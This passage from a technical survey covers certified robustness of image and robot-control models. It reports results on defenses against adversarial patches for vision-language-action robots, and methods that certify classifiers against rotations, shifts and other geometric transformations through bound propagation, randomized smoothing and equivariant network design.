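| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Some individual results are weaker than the averages. With hostile textures, OpenVLA-OFT completed 88% to 94% of episodes in the first three suites but only 40% of the long tasks. Against patches, π0 succeeded in 82% of the spatial tasks, but only 36% were certified. The 94.0% certified rate of OpenVLA-OFT is far above the 50% calibration target, so the test episodes must have been more consistent than typical calibration episodes. The results do not include success rates for the undefended models under the same attacks, so they do not show how much the defense contributed.

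A trial with a real robot arm does allow that comparison. The π0.5 model had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, ten times in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with both the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

Masking also takes many runs of the model. With an 8 by 8 grid of masks, one of the settings Lu and colleagues tried, a query takes 66 runs if the first anchor is accepted and up to 4,161 if every anchor is rejected. As with PatchCleanser, using more and smaller masks raised both success and certified rates.

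### What remains after the patch is gone

A month after *CertVLA*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a robot recovers once a patch disappears, in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They tested OpenVLA-OFT without a defense on LIBERO's long and goal suites. With the patch in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on the long tasks and from 94% to 20% on the goal tasks. They then removed the patch partway through an episode, restored the simulator to exactly the state the robot had reached, and let the same model continue on clean images with the same number of steps left.

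They compared the results with episodes disturbed in three other ways. In the first, the patch had random content. In the other two, there was no patch, and the researchers added errors to the robot's actions as large as those the attack had caused, either in a new random direction each time or in one constant direction. The table shows how many episodes still succeeded when clean images returned five chunks (two seconds) after the patch began to affect the actions.

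| Before clean images returned | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Equally large errors, constant direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Equally large errors, random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% |

No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ran out of steps. The robot had apparently reached positions from which it could not finish in time. Wu and colleagues did not identify what makes those positions bad, and they tested only one kind of attack, only in simulation.

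CertVLA's tolerance limits the size of an action error, but errors of equal size in this comparison differed greatly in how much harm they caused. These errors came from an undefended model and may well have been larger than CertVLA would accept, so it remains open whether smaller, certified errors can also add up to a failure. The results also support voiding an episode's certificate after a single failed query, because later chunks may all be consistent with clean predictions yet start from a position that the robot cannot recover from.

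Delay also weakens defenses that warn of an attack and hand over control. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the model on states that attacks had caused and let it take over while the patch stayed in view. It completed 47.4% of long-task episodes when it took over after one chunk and 20.5% after five, compared with 7.7% for the original model. On the goal tasks, the same 1.6-second delay lowered its success from 88.1% to 39.3%.

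## Certifying rotated and shifted images with bounds and smoothing

Masking and voting work against patches because a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. A rotation changes almost every pixel, so no clean part remains. But the attacker chooses only one number, the angle, and both bound propagation and randomized smoothing can take advantage of this.

### How pixels change with the angle

Each pixel of a rotated image blends the four pixels around a source point in the original. As the angle grows, the source point moves along an arc around the centre. Its two coordinates are sums of sines and cosines, and the blending multiplies them together, so the pixel's value follows a curve. When the arc crosses a pixel grid line, the blend switches to a different set of four pixels, which can put a kink in the curve. In a 224 by 224 image, a one-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the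 centre by about 1.7 pixels, enough to cross several grid lines.

The simplest way to handle these curves is to record the lowest and highest value of each pixel and continue with interval bound propagation. But this treats the pixels as independent, although they all depend on the same angle. Suppose an edge passes over two pixels as the image turns from 0 to 10 degrees. Pixel a brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 while pixel b darkens from 0.8 to 0.2, and the network answers correctly as long as a + b is above 0.8. Intervals allow both pixels to be 0.2 at once, which gives a sum of 0.4, so the proof fails even though no angle makes both pixels that dark.

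Suppose instead that each curve stays within 0.05 of a straight line. If t runs from 0 to 1 as the image turns, then

0.2 + 0.6t − 0.05 ≤ a ≤ 0.2 + 0.6t + 0.05

0.8 − 0.6t − 0.05 ≤ b ≤ 0.8 − 0.6t + 0.05

Adding the two lines cancels t and leaves a + b between 0.9 and 1.1, so the proof succeeds. The width of the range has fallen from 1.2 to 0.2, and the remaining width comes only from the bend in the curves.

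### DeepG's linear bounds

Balunović and colleagues built DeepG in 2019 to find such lines for every pixel. For the lower line, it works in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some randomly chosen angles. Find the line that stays below all these values and is closest to them on average.
2. Calculate a limit on how far this line rises above the true curve anywhere in the range.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

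The upper line works the same way. The proof needs step 2 because the line from step 1 may be wrong between the sampled angles. DeepG first calculates a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change with the angle. Within any interval of angles, the gap is at most its value at the midpoint plus this rate limit times half the interval's width. DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the highest bound on the gap, until no interval's bound exceeds the largest gap found so far by more than a small tolerance.

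Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps with the handwritten-digit pixel described earlier, at position (5, 1). At angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, its values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Step 1 gives the line 1.07 − 0.90φ. At 45 degrees (about 0.785 radians), the line is at 0.36, above the pixel's true value of 0.30. Step 2 finds a gap of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the line is never more than 0.10 too high. Step 3 lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

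DeepG splits a wide range of angles into pieces and finds separate linear bounds for each, since a curve is straighter over a short range. It passes these bounds to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries them through the network. DeepG certifies the image if DeepPoly succeeds on every piece.

Balunović and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on 100 images per dataset. The two right-hand columns give the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

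| Dataset and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

Bounding the whole transformation at once matters as much as using linear bounds. Balunović and colleagues also tried linear bounds for each arithmetic step separately. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG. In another test, DeepG certified 96.5% of images in 1.2 seconds each with 100 sampled angles, and 98.2% in 46 seconds each with 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance.

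Training made a bigger difference. For the MNIST shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images for a normally trained network and 77% for one trained on shifted images and adversarial changes to pixel values. A residual network with 312,000 neurons, also trained against pixel attacks, had 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and DeepG certified 91.1% of its correct answers for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Verification took 528 seconds per image on average.

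### Bounds fast enough for training

Certified training needs bounds for every image in every pass through the data. DeepG took about 25 seconds per image to find its linear bounds for the residual networks, so one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about two weeks, before any verification. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) went back to plain intervals, computed over very small ranges of angle. Pixel values hardly change over a thousandth of a degree, so ignoring that all the pixels depend on the same angle loosens the bounds only slightly.

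Their method, Certified Geometric Training, saves time because the blending weights depend only on the transformation and the image size. In a 3 by 3 image scaled by up to 2%, a corner pixel's source point moves by at most 0.02 pixels in each direction. The corner keeps a weight between 0.96 and 1, and its two direct neighbours get between 0 and 0.02 each. If the corner has the value 0.55 and its neighbours 0.50 and 0.53, the method returns a range of 0.53 to 0.57, but the true value never exceeds 0.55 because the weights cannot all be at their highest at once. The weight ranges are the same for every 3 by 3 image, so a graphics card can calculate them once and apply them to a whole batch. The method also skips the zero weights, which typically make up more than 99% of the total.

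Going through all the narrow intervals for every training image would still take too long. Yang and colleagues therefore draw one random angle θ for each batch and minimise

κ · loss(image at θ) + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss(all angles from θ − ν to θ + ν)

The interval bounds give the worst case. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network learns to classify before it has to satisfy the bounds. The random angles cover the whole range over many batches, and the final check goes through every interval.

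The table compares the method with DeepG on the same hardware. Certified accuracy here is calculated over all test images, including misclassified ones. The DeepG figures come from 100 images and the others from 10,000.

| Dataset and permitted change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | DeepG | 99.1% | 86.0% | 19.1 |
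| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | Certified Geometric Training | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | DeepG | 71.2% | 65.0% | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | Certified Geometric Training | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | DeepG | 68.5% | 39.0% | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | Certified Geometric Training | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.26 |

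On DeepG's own 100 images, the new method and DeepG both certified 65% for the 10-degree rotation, so the new method improved only speed and clean accuracy there. For this kind of attack, training the network to suit crude bounds worked at least as well as refining the bounds.

The speed allowed tests on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a wide residual network reached 32.2% clean and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The check divided that range into 10,000 intervals and took about one second per image.

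Yang and colleagues also tested a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. With ordinary training, its average error was 6.07 degrees, but for camera images rotated by up to 2 degrees the bounds allowed any steering angle from −90 to 90 degrees. Certified training narrowed the guaranteed range to 5.4 degrees on average and lowered the error to 5.36 degrees. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, gave a lower error of 4.85 degrees, but the guaranteed range was still 178 degrees.

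### Two lines instead of one

Using several lines can also tighten the bounds. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel from below by the highest of several lines and from above by the lowest of several. They find the lines with DeepG's method of sampling and shifting, and use two on each side in their experiments.

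The verifier requires a convex region, so the lower bound can only bend upwards and the upper bound only downwards. This limits how much extra lines can tighten the bounds. In DeepG's example, the sampled values fall slowly at first and then steeply, so a second line can tighten the upper bound but not the lower one. Batten and colleagues found that two lines help most when the curve has a single sharp peak or dip.

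Using two lines instead of one raised the share of images certified for a small convolutional network from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. This test used 50 MNIST images, with no splitting of the range and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The average time for the rotations fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because the verifier needed less searching. The tighter bounds also helped the verifier find rotations that changed the network's answer. For a six-layer network and rotations of up to 15 degrees, it found one for 32% of images, compared with 12% when it used single lines.

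The advantage of two lines over one nearly disappears when the range is already split into small pieces. On CIFAR-10, with rotation of up to 2 degrees and shear of up to 2%, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two, so almost all of the improvement over DeepG came from their more exact verifier.

Work on bounds continued in 2026 with aviation in mind. Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG for rotations, shifts, shears and scaling, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extended verification to camera movements in space. DeepG's MNIST results suggest that robustness training could greatly help the second study's runway classifier, and the study proposes such training as future work.

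### Smoothing over the transformation

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead adds noise to the transformation's parameter. For shifts, the system moves the image by many random distances, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label.

The proof requires the transformation to compose, meaning that a change by γ followed by a change by β gives the same image as a single change by γ + β. If an attacker has already shifted the image by γ, the random shifts then simply centre on γ instead of 0. The certificate has the same form as the usual ℓ2 one. With noise of standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any γ up to

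(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's probability and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. With σ = 10 pixels, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the system certifies shifts of up to 12.8 pixels. The formula measures the shift itself, so it makes no difference how much the pixel values change.

In *TSS*, Li and colleagues identify which transformations fit this rule. Brightness changes do, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur does too, if measured by the square of its radius. Combined changes of brightness and contrast need a modified formula. Whole-pixel shifts fit if mirrored image content fills the gap at the edge, but not if the gap is black, since shifting right and then back leaves a black strip.

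Rotation and scaling do not compose exactly on pixel images. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels again. This difference is the interpolation error. In practice, a defender can often ignore it. Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. A vote over 1,000 random rotations restored accuracy to 76%, but did not prove robustness.

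One method certifies rotated images by bounding the ℓ2 size of the interpolation error and smoothing twice. The outer vote is taken over copies of the image rotated by random angles. For each angle, an inner vote over copies with pixel noise gives a label that cannot change unless the pixel values change by more than the error bound. On ImageNet, with 200 angles and 2,500 noisy copies per angle, the method certified 16% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Smoothing alone took about 400 seconds per image. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

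The figure is low largely because the network must tolerate pixel noise. The ImageNet network that Fischer and colleagues trained to do so classified only 38% of clean images correctly. On a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, the corresponding network reached 78%, and they certified 50% of images. For the ImageNet certificates, computing the largest error over all attack angles took too long, so they used the largest error over ten random angles. Formally, the result therefore covers only an attacker who picks angles at random.

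Interpolation also makes it harder to certify an image that someone may already have rotated. Repainting the same region restores an image attacked with a patch, but rotating an image back by the same angle doesn't restore it. Fischer and colleagues calculate a range for every pixel of the unknown original. In their example, the received image has been rotated by between 23 and 26 degrees, so one pixel of the original must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. They derive an error limit from these ranges, but it is looser and takes more work to compute. For MNIST, they also used the training images to estimate a single error limit that should hold for 99% of images. With it, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated digits had the same label as the original, and that label was correct.

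### Covering the gaps between grid angles

Li and colleagues take another route for rotation and scaling, and it closes the gap in the ImageNet proof. They use only pixel noise. The program rotates the clean image to a grid of angles α₁ to α_N and calculates an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each one. If every angle in between produces an image close enough to one of the grid images, the certificates cover the whole range. The condition is

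max over α of min over i of ‖ x rotated by α − x rotated by αᵢ ‖₂ < R

where R is the smallest certified radius on the grid. Every grid image must also receive the correct label.

Suppose the noise has σ = 0.5 and the winning label has a probability of at least 0.99 at every grid angle. The radius is then 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If every rotated image is within 0.9 of its nearest grid image, the proof succeeds. But if the probability at one angle is only 0.9, the radius there is 0.64 and the proof fails. A finer grid would reduce the distance of 0.9 but would require more certificates.

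The program must also put a sound limit on the distance, which varies continuously with the angle too. Between two grid angles, it rotates the image to many further angles and measures the distances to the grid images. It then uses the image's contrast and each pixel's distance from the centre to calculate how fast the squared distance can change, which limits how high it can rise between two measurements. The classifier runs only at the grid angles. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 grid angles with 200 further angles in each gap, and the distance calculations took less than two seconds per image. The classifier may still run up to 10,000 times per grid angle, although the program stops early once an angle has clearly passed or failed.

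TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes the empty corners and the jumps they cause, but it discards about a fifth of a square image.

Li and colleagues report a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images, on which an undefended classifier had 74.4% clean accuracy. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of their attacks.

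| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

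Smoothing made the classifier much more robust to shifts and brightness changes. It provided a proof of robustness to rotation alone but barely improved measured accuracy, and the undefended network did better than the smoothed one against scaling. This is probably because the pixel noise makes images harder to recognise and doesn't resemble a rotation or a change of scale.

*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations that have no simple composition rule, using a small neural network to imitate them. On simple transformations it certified slightly less than TSS, with 65.6% compared with 70.6% for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees.

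### Size, cost and certainty

On CIFAR-10, bounds and smoothing give fairly similar results for small rotations. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Certified Geometric Training certified 63.2% of images, while TSS certified 70.6%. For up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues report 63.6% for TSS and 10.6% for DeepG. Part of this gap comes from network size, because smoothing only needs the network's outputs and can use a large network, while DeepG's CIFAR-10 network had at most four convolutional layers.

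So far, only smoothing has been used to certify images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Among the bound-based methods described here, the largest classification test used Tiny ImageNet, with 56 by 56 pixel images and rotations of 5 degrees. But the smoothing method TSS took about 1,200 seconds to analyse one ImageNet image, while Certified Geometric Training, which uses bounds, took one second per image on Tiny ImageNet.

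The bounds also certify the network itself, which needs only one run to classify an image after deployment. A smoothing certificate applies only to the majority vote, so the deployed system must still take that vote, running the network up to 10,000 times per image. Some smoothing certificates may also be wrong. At a 0.1% error rate, the expected number of false certificates among Li and colleagues' 500 ImageNet images is at most 0.5. This risk is negligible for a benchmark, but Yang and colleagues consider it a possible obstacle in safety-critical uses such as driving.

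### GeoRobust's estimated guarantee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, search directly for the worst transformation, the one that gives the true class its lowest lead over its rivals. Their tool, GeoRobust, needs only the network's outputs. It divides the space of angles, shifts and scales into boxes, runs the network at the centre of each, and keeps dividing the boxes that look most likely to contain the worst transformation. With enough divisions, the search approaches the true minimum. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 2.4 to 4.5 seconds per image.

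GeoRobust calls an image verified if an estimate of the lowest possible lead is above zero:

estimated lowest lead = lowest lead found − steepest slope seen × size of its box

GeoRobust estimates the slope from the points its search has tried. A sound certificate would need a slope that the network can never exceed, as in DeepG and TSS. If the correct class's lead drops sharply between the tested points, GeoRobust can verify an image that an attacker could still defeat, so its verified accuracy is good evidence of robustness but not a proof. For CIFAR-10 rotations, this accuracy exactly matched that of a dense grid search, at 74.8% for 10 degrees and 66.4% for 30 degrees.

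This speed let Wang and colleagues compare 18 ImageNet classifiers under combined rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22 pixels and scaling up to 10%. ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 10.6% under the worst combinations the search found. The most robust network, a large vision transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%, and GeoRobust verified 58.2% accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust. The relation is loose, though, since a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters kept 54.2% accuracy while a vision transformer with 88 million kept 23.4%.

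## Networks built to ignore rotations and shifts

The bounds and smoothing methods in the previous section certify a range of angles separately for each image. A network can instead be built with a symmetry that prevents certain rotations or shifts from changing its answer. A single proof, based only on the network's design, then covers every image.

### Averaging over four quarter-turns

The turns of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. In a group, combining any two transformations gives another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Here the turn by 0 degrees is the identity, which leaves the image unchanged, and four turns of 90 degrees restore the original. The turns between −10 and 10 degrees are not a group, because two turns of 10 degrees make 20.

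The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce, here the four orientations. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in the group. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so turning the input turns the output in the same way. A whole-image classifier should be invariant, while a system that labels every pixel should be equivariant.

Any classifier f becomes invariant if one averages its scores over the orbit:

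F(x) = ¼ [ f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) ]

For the turned image rx, the formula gives

F(rx) = ¼ [ f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) + f(r⁴x) ]

Since r⁴x = x, these are the same four terms in a different order, so F(rx) = F(x). Repeating the argument covers the other two turns. The proof is exact because a quarter-turn moves each pixel to the position of another pixel, without blending pixel values.

Every correct answer of F is therefore certified against an attacker who can rotate the image by any multiple of 90 degrees, so certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. F needs four runs of the network per image and may have lower clean accuracy than f. Suppose f gives an upright ship a score of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.05 for "plane", but gives the three rotated copies 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for "ship" and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 for "plane". The averages are 0.45 for "ship" and 0.46 for "plane", so F gives the wrong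 label in all four orientations, although f was right about the upright image.

### Building the symmetry into the layers

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, made each layer equivariant instead of averaging whole runs. An ordinary convolution slides a filter, a small grid of weights, over the image, so shifting the image shifts the output. Turning the image does not simply turn the output, because the filter keeps its orientation. A group convolution therefore applies each filter in all four orientations:

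[f ⋆ ψ](g) = sum over pixels y of f(y) · ψ(g⁻¹y)

Here f is the image, ψ is the filter, and g is any combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. The output consists of four maps, one for each orientation of the filter.

For example, a 2 by 2 filter has weights of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. On a patch with a white top row and a black bottom row, the filter gives 2. Copies of the filter turned clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees give 0, −2 and 0. If the patch turns clockwise by 90 degrees, the four responses become 0, 2, 0 and −2, which are the same numbers moved along by one place.

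Later layers receive the four maps and sum over all combinations h of shifts and turns instead of over pixels. If someone transforms the input by u, the layer computes

sum over h of f(u⁻¹h) · ψ(g⁻¹h) = sum over h of f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹uh) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g)

The last expression is the original output, transformed by u. The middle step replaces h with uh, which runs through the same group in a different order, as in the averaging proof. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it preserves the symmetry. Finally, the network takes the largest value over the four orientations, which makes the answer invariant.

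The proof does not depend on the weights or the image, so the guarantee holds before and after training and for images unlike any in the training set. However, someone must check that every layer and its implementation respect the symmetry. Cohen and Welling point out that a layer that keeps only every second position is equivariant to fewer transformations. If such a layer keeps columns 0 and 2 of a map four columns wide, a half-turn of the image moves the contents of columns 3 and 1 into those places, and the layer selects different values.

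Cohen and Welling's network had an error of 2.28% on randomly rotated MNIST digits, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary network with about as many weights. A version that took the maximum over orientations after every layer had an error of 3.21%. It discarded the orientation of each part of a digit before later layers could compare it with the orientations of the other parts.

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, extended the idea to finer rotations with steerable filters. A steerable filter k must satisfy

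k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹)

for every rotation g and every point x. The matrices ρ_in and ρ_out describe how the layer's input and output features change when the image turns. If the features are plain numbers that only move with the image, the rule becomes k(gx) = k(x), and the filter must have the same value all the way round each ring. If the output at each point is an arrow that should turn with the image, the filter's own arrows have to turn along the ring, for instance by all pointing outwards.

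The rule is linear in the filter k, so any weighted sum of filters that satisfy it also satisfies it. One can therefore calculate a set of basic filters in advance and train only their weights. Trained on 12,000 images of rotated digits, an ordinary network had an error of 2.87%. The error was 1.02% for a network with four orientations, 0.80% for one with twelve, and 1.01% for the best network built to handle all rotations.

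### A turn of 45 degrees

Weiler and Cesa note that on a pixel grid only quarter-turns and mirror flips are exact symmetries. If a black image has one white pixel at (1, 0), just right of the centre, a 45-degree turn should move it to about (0.71, 0.71), where the grid has no pixel. Interpolation instead gives a brightness of 0.59 at (1, 1) and 0.21 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a second 45-degree turn, the brightness at (0, 1) is only 0.38, whereas a single quarter-turn would make it 1.

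The averaging proof then fails because eight turns of 45 degrees no longer restore the image, so an average over eight orientations is only approximately invariant. Weiler and Cesa's basic filters, which vary like waves around each ring, also cause errors. A small ring passes through too few pixels to represent a high-frequency wave, so the wave looks like a lower-frequency one and breaks equivariance. They remove the waves whose frequency is too high for each ring, which makes the layers approximately equivariant. A certificate for a 45-degree turn still needs the bounds or smoothing of the previous section.

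### Measuring and bounding approximate symmetry

Researchers usually measure how far a network is from equivariance with the relative error

‖ f(gx) − g f(x) ‖ / ‖ f(x) ‖

*GC-LIF* (2026) reports this error for a network whose units communicate in spikes. With one, two or four orientations, the only error was numerical rounding, about one part in ten million. With eight orientations, the test first smooths the images and fades them out towards the edge, so that the border doesn't affect the result. This is sensible for testing a design, but it leaves out errors that an attacker could exploit with ordinary images. *REViT-v2* (2026) tests a vision transformer with random weights on 1,024 ImageNet images, which separates the symmetry of the design from anything that training adds.

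These formulas require knowing how the internal features should change when the image turns. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) avoids this by comparing which images have similar features before and after the turn. In a test of exactly equivariant networks at every half degree of rotation, this measure showed no error at the angles where there should be none. An earlier measure did not identify any of these networks as equivariant.

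According to the same paper, training on transformed images generally makes ordinary networks more equivariant, but training alone can leave large errors. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) studies images with borders, where a shift moves some pixels out of view. Its constrained networks were equivariant to within rounding error after training, though for shifts this held only at points far enough from the border. A network without the constraint had relative errors of 1.5 to 1.8, so the error was larger than the output.

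*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves a bound on equivariance error that holds for all inputs and transformations, whereas a measured error covers only those tested. Each layer is the sum of an equivariant part and a non-equivariant part multiplied by a factor γ. The bound shrinks to zero with these factors, but it includes a constant raised to a power that grows with the number of layers, so it may be very loose for deep networks. If such a bound shows that no score can change by more than ε, an image is certified whenever the true class leads by more than 2ε. The theorem also assumes that the equivariant part is exact, which a pixel grid allows only for quarter-turns and flips.

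*Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) splits each layer into its equivariant and non-equivariant parts and penalises the second part during training. The penalty covers the whole orbit instead of a sample of transformations. A small penalty does not by itself limit how much the final scores can change when the input is transformed.

### Why a shift by one pixel can change the answer

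Convolutions are equivariant to shifts, but most networks also shrink their feature maps, and this breaks the symmetry. Suppose a layer takes the maximum of each pair of neighbours in the row

0 0 1 1 0 0

The output is 0 1 0. If the row shifts right by one position, it becomes 0 0 0 1 1 0, and the output becomes 0 1 1. The average doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, so even a network that averages over all positions at the end can return a different score.

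*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling with stride 2 into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every overlapping pair of neighbouring values, so the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 becomes 0 1 1 1 0 0 if it wraps around at the end. This step is equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The second step keeps every other value, and shifting the input by one changes which values it keeps. Shifting the input by two keeps the same values and moves the output by one. Each further halving doubles the required shift, so a network that halves its maps five times is only guaranteed to ignore shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

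Zhang's remedy is to blur the row between the two steps. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the layer returns 0.25, 1, 0.25 for the original row and 0, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. Both outputs now average 0.5, but they still differ, and a later ReLU can make their averages differ again. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and replaces negative numbers with zero, the original row gives 0, 0.25, 0 and the shifted row gives only zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) show in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that even a perfect blur would not solve this.

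With blurring, a ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet image the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Azulay and Weiss found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of blurred networks up to 20% of the time on images unlike the training data.

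Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, uses the data to choose which values to keep. Keeping every other value of 0 1 1 1 0 0 gives either 0 1 0 or 1 1 0, and the method keeps the one with the larger norm, 1 1 0. If the row is shifted one place to the right, the options are 0 1 1 and 0 1 0, and the method keeps 0 1 1. This is the first output moved by one place, so every later layer computes the same values in shifted positions, and the final average is identical. For images, there are four options instead of two. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest norm with a choice that the network learns.

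The method can fail if two grids have the same norm. In the row 3 5 4 0, the grids 3 4 and 5 0 both have norm 5. If the program always takes the first grid in a tie, it keeps 3 4 from this row but 0 5 after the row shifts by one. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, ties affected two images for one version of the network and ten for another.

Exactness also requires that pixels shifted off one side return on the other and that the convolutions wrap around in the same way. The table gives Chaman and Dokmanić's results for how often a ResNet-18 gave a CIFAR-10 image and a shifted copy the same label. For the last column, they added three black pixels on every side and cut out a random 32 by 32 square. The training data included no shifted images.

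| Downsampling | Wrap-around shifts | Shifted crops with black borders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blurred, filter five wide | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive and blurred | 100% | 96.3% |

With ordinary borders, the adaptive method was no better than the stronger blur. Its exact guarantee is for wrap-around shifts, which seldom occur in practice because a moving camera does not produce them. The guarantee is strong for those shifts, since one run covers all 50,176 of them for a 224 by 224 image. For real borders, a simple alternative is to run the network on every permitted shift, which takes 49 runs for shifts of up to three pixels each way. Neither approach covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which require interpolation.

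In systems that label every pixel, the layers that enlarge the maps again must also account for the adaptive layer's choice of grid. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) explains that how far the adaptive layer's output moves depends on that choice.

### Extending other certificates

Invariance can also enlarge a certificate that does not involve rotation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) starts from a set B of inputs on which a certificate guarantees the classifier's answer. If the classifier f is invariant under a group, the guarantee extends to every transformed copy gz, with z in B and g in the group, because f(gz) = f(z), which is the certified answer.

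Schuchardt and Günnemann apply this to point clouds, which describe a shape by the coordinates of points on it. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise preserves invariance to shifts, rotations and reordering of the points, because the noise has the same distribution in every direction and for every point. For a classifier that ignores shifts, the certificate becomes

‖ Δ − average movement of the points ‖ < R

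where Δ contains the movement of each point and R is the usual smoothing radius. Suppose a shape consists of two points on a line, at 0 and 3, and R is 1. An attacker moves them to 10 and 13.5, an ℓ2 distance of 14.5. The average movement is 10.25, which leaves −0.25 and 0.25, with a norm of 0.35, so the answer is certified.

For rotations, the certificate turns the altered shape to match the original as closely as possible and then measures the distance between them. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested it on shapes with a small random change (ℓ2 size 0.1), which they then rotated by up to 10 degrees. The ordinary smoothing certificate covered almost none of the shapes at 2 degrees, while the invariance-aware certificate covered a nearly constant share up to 10 degrees.

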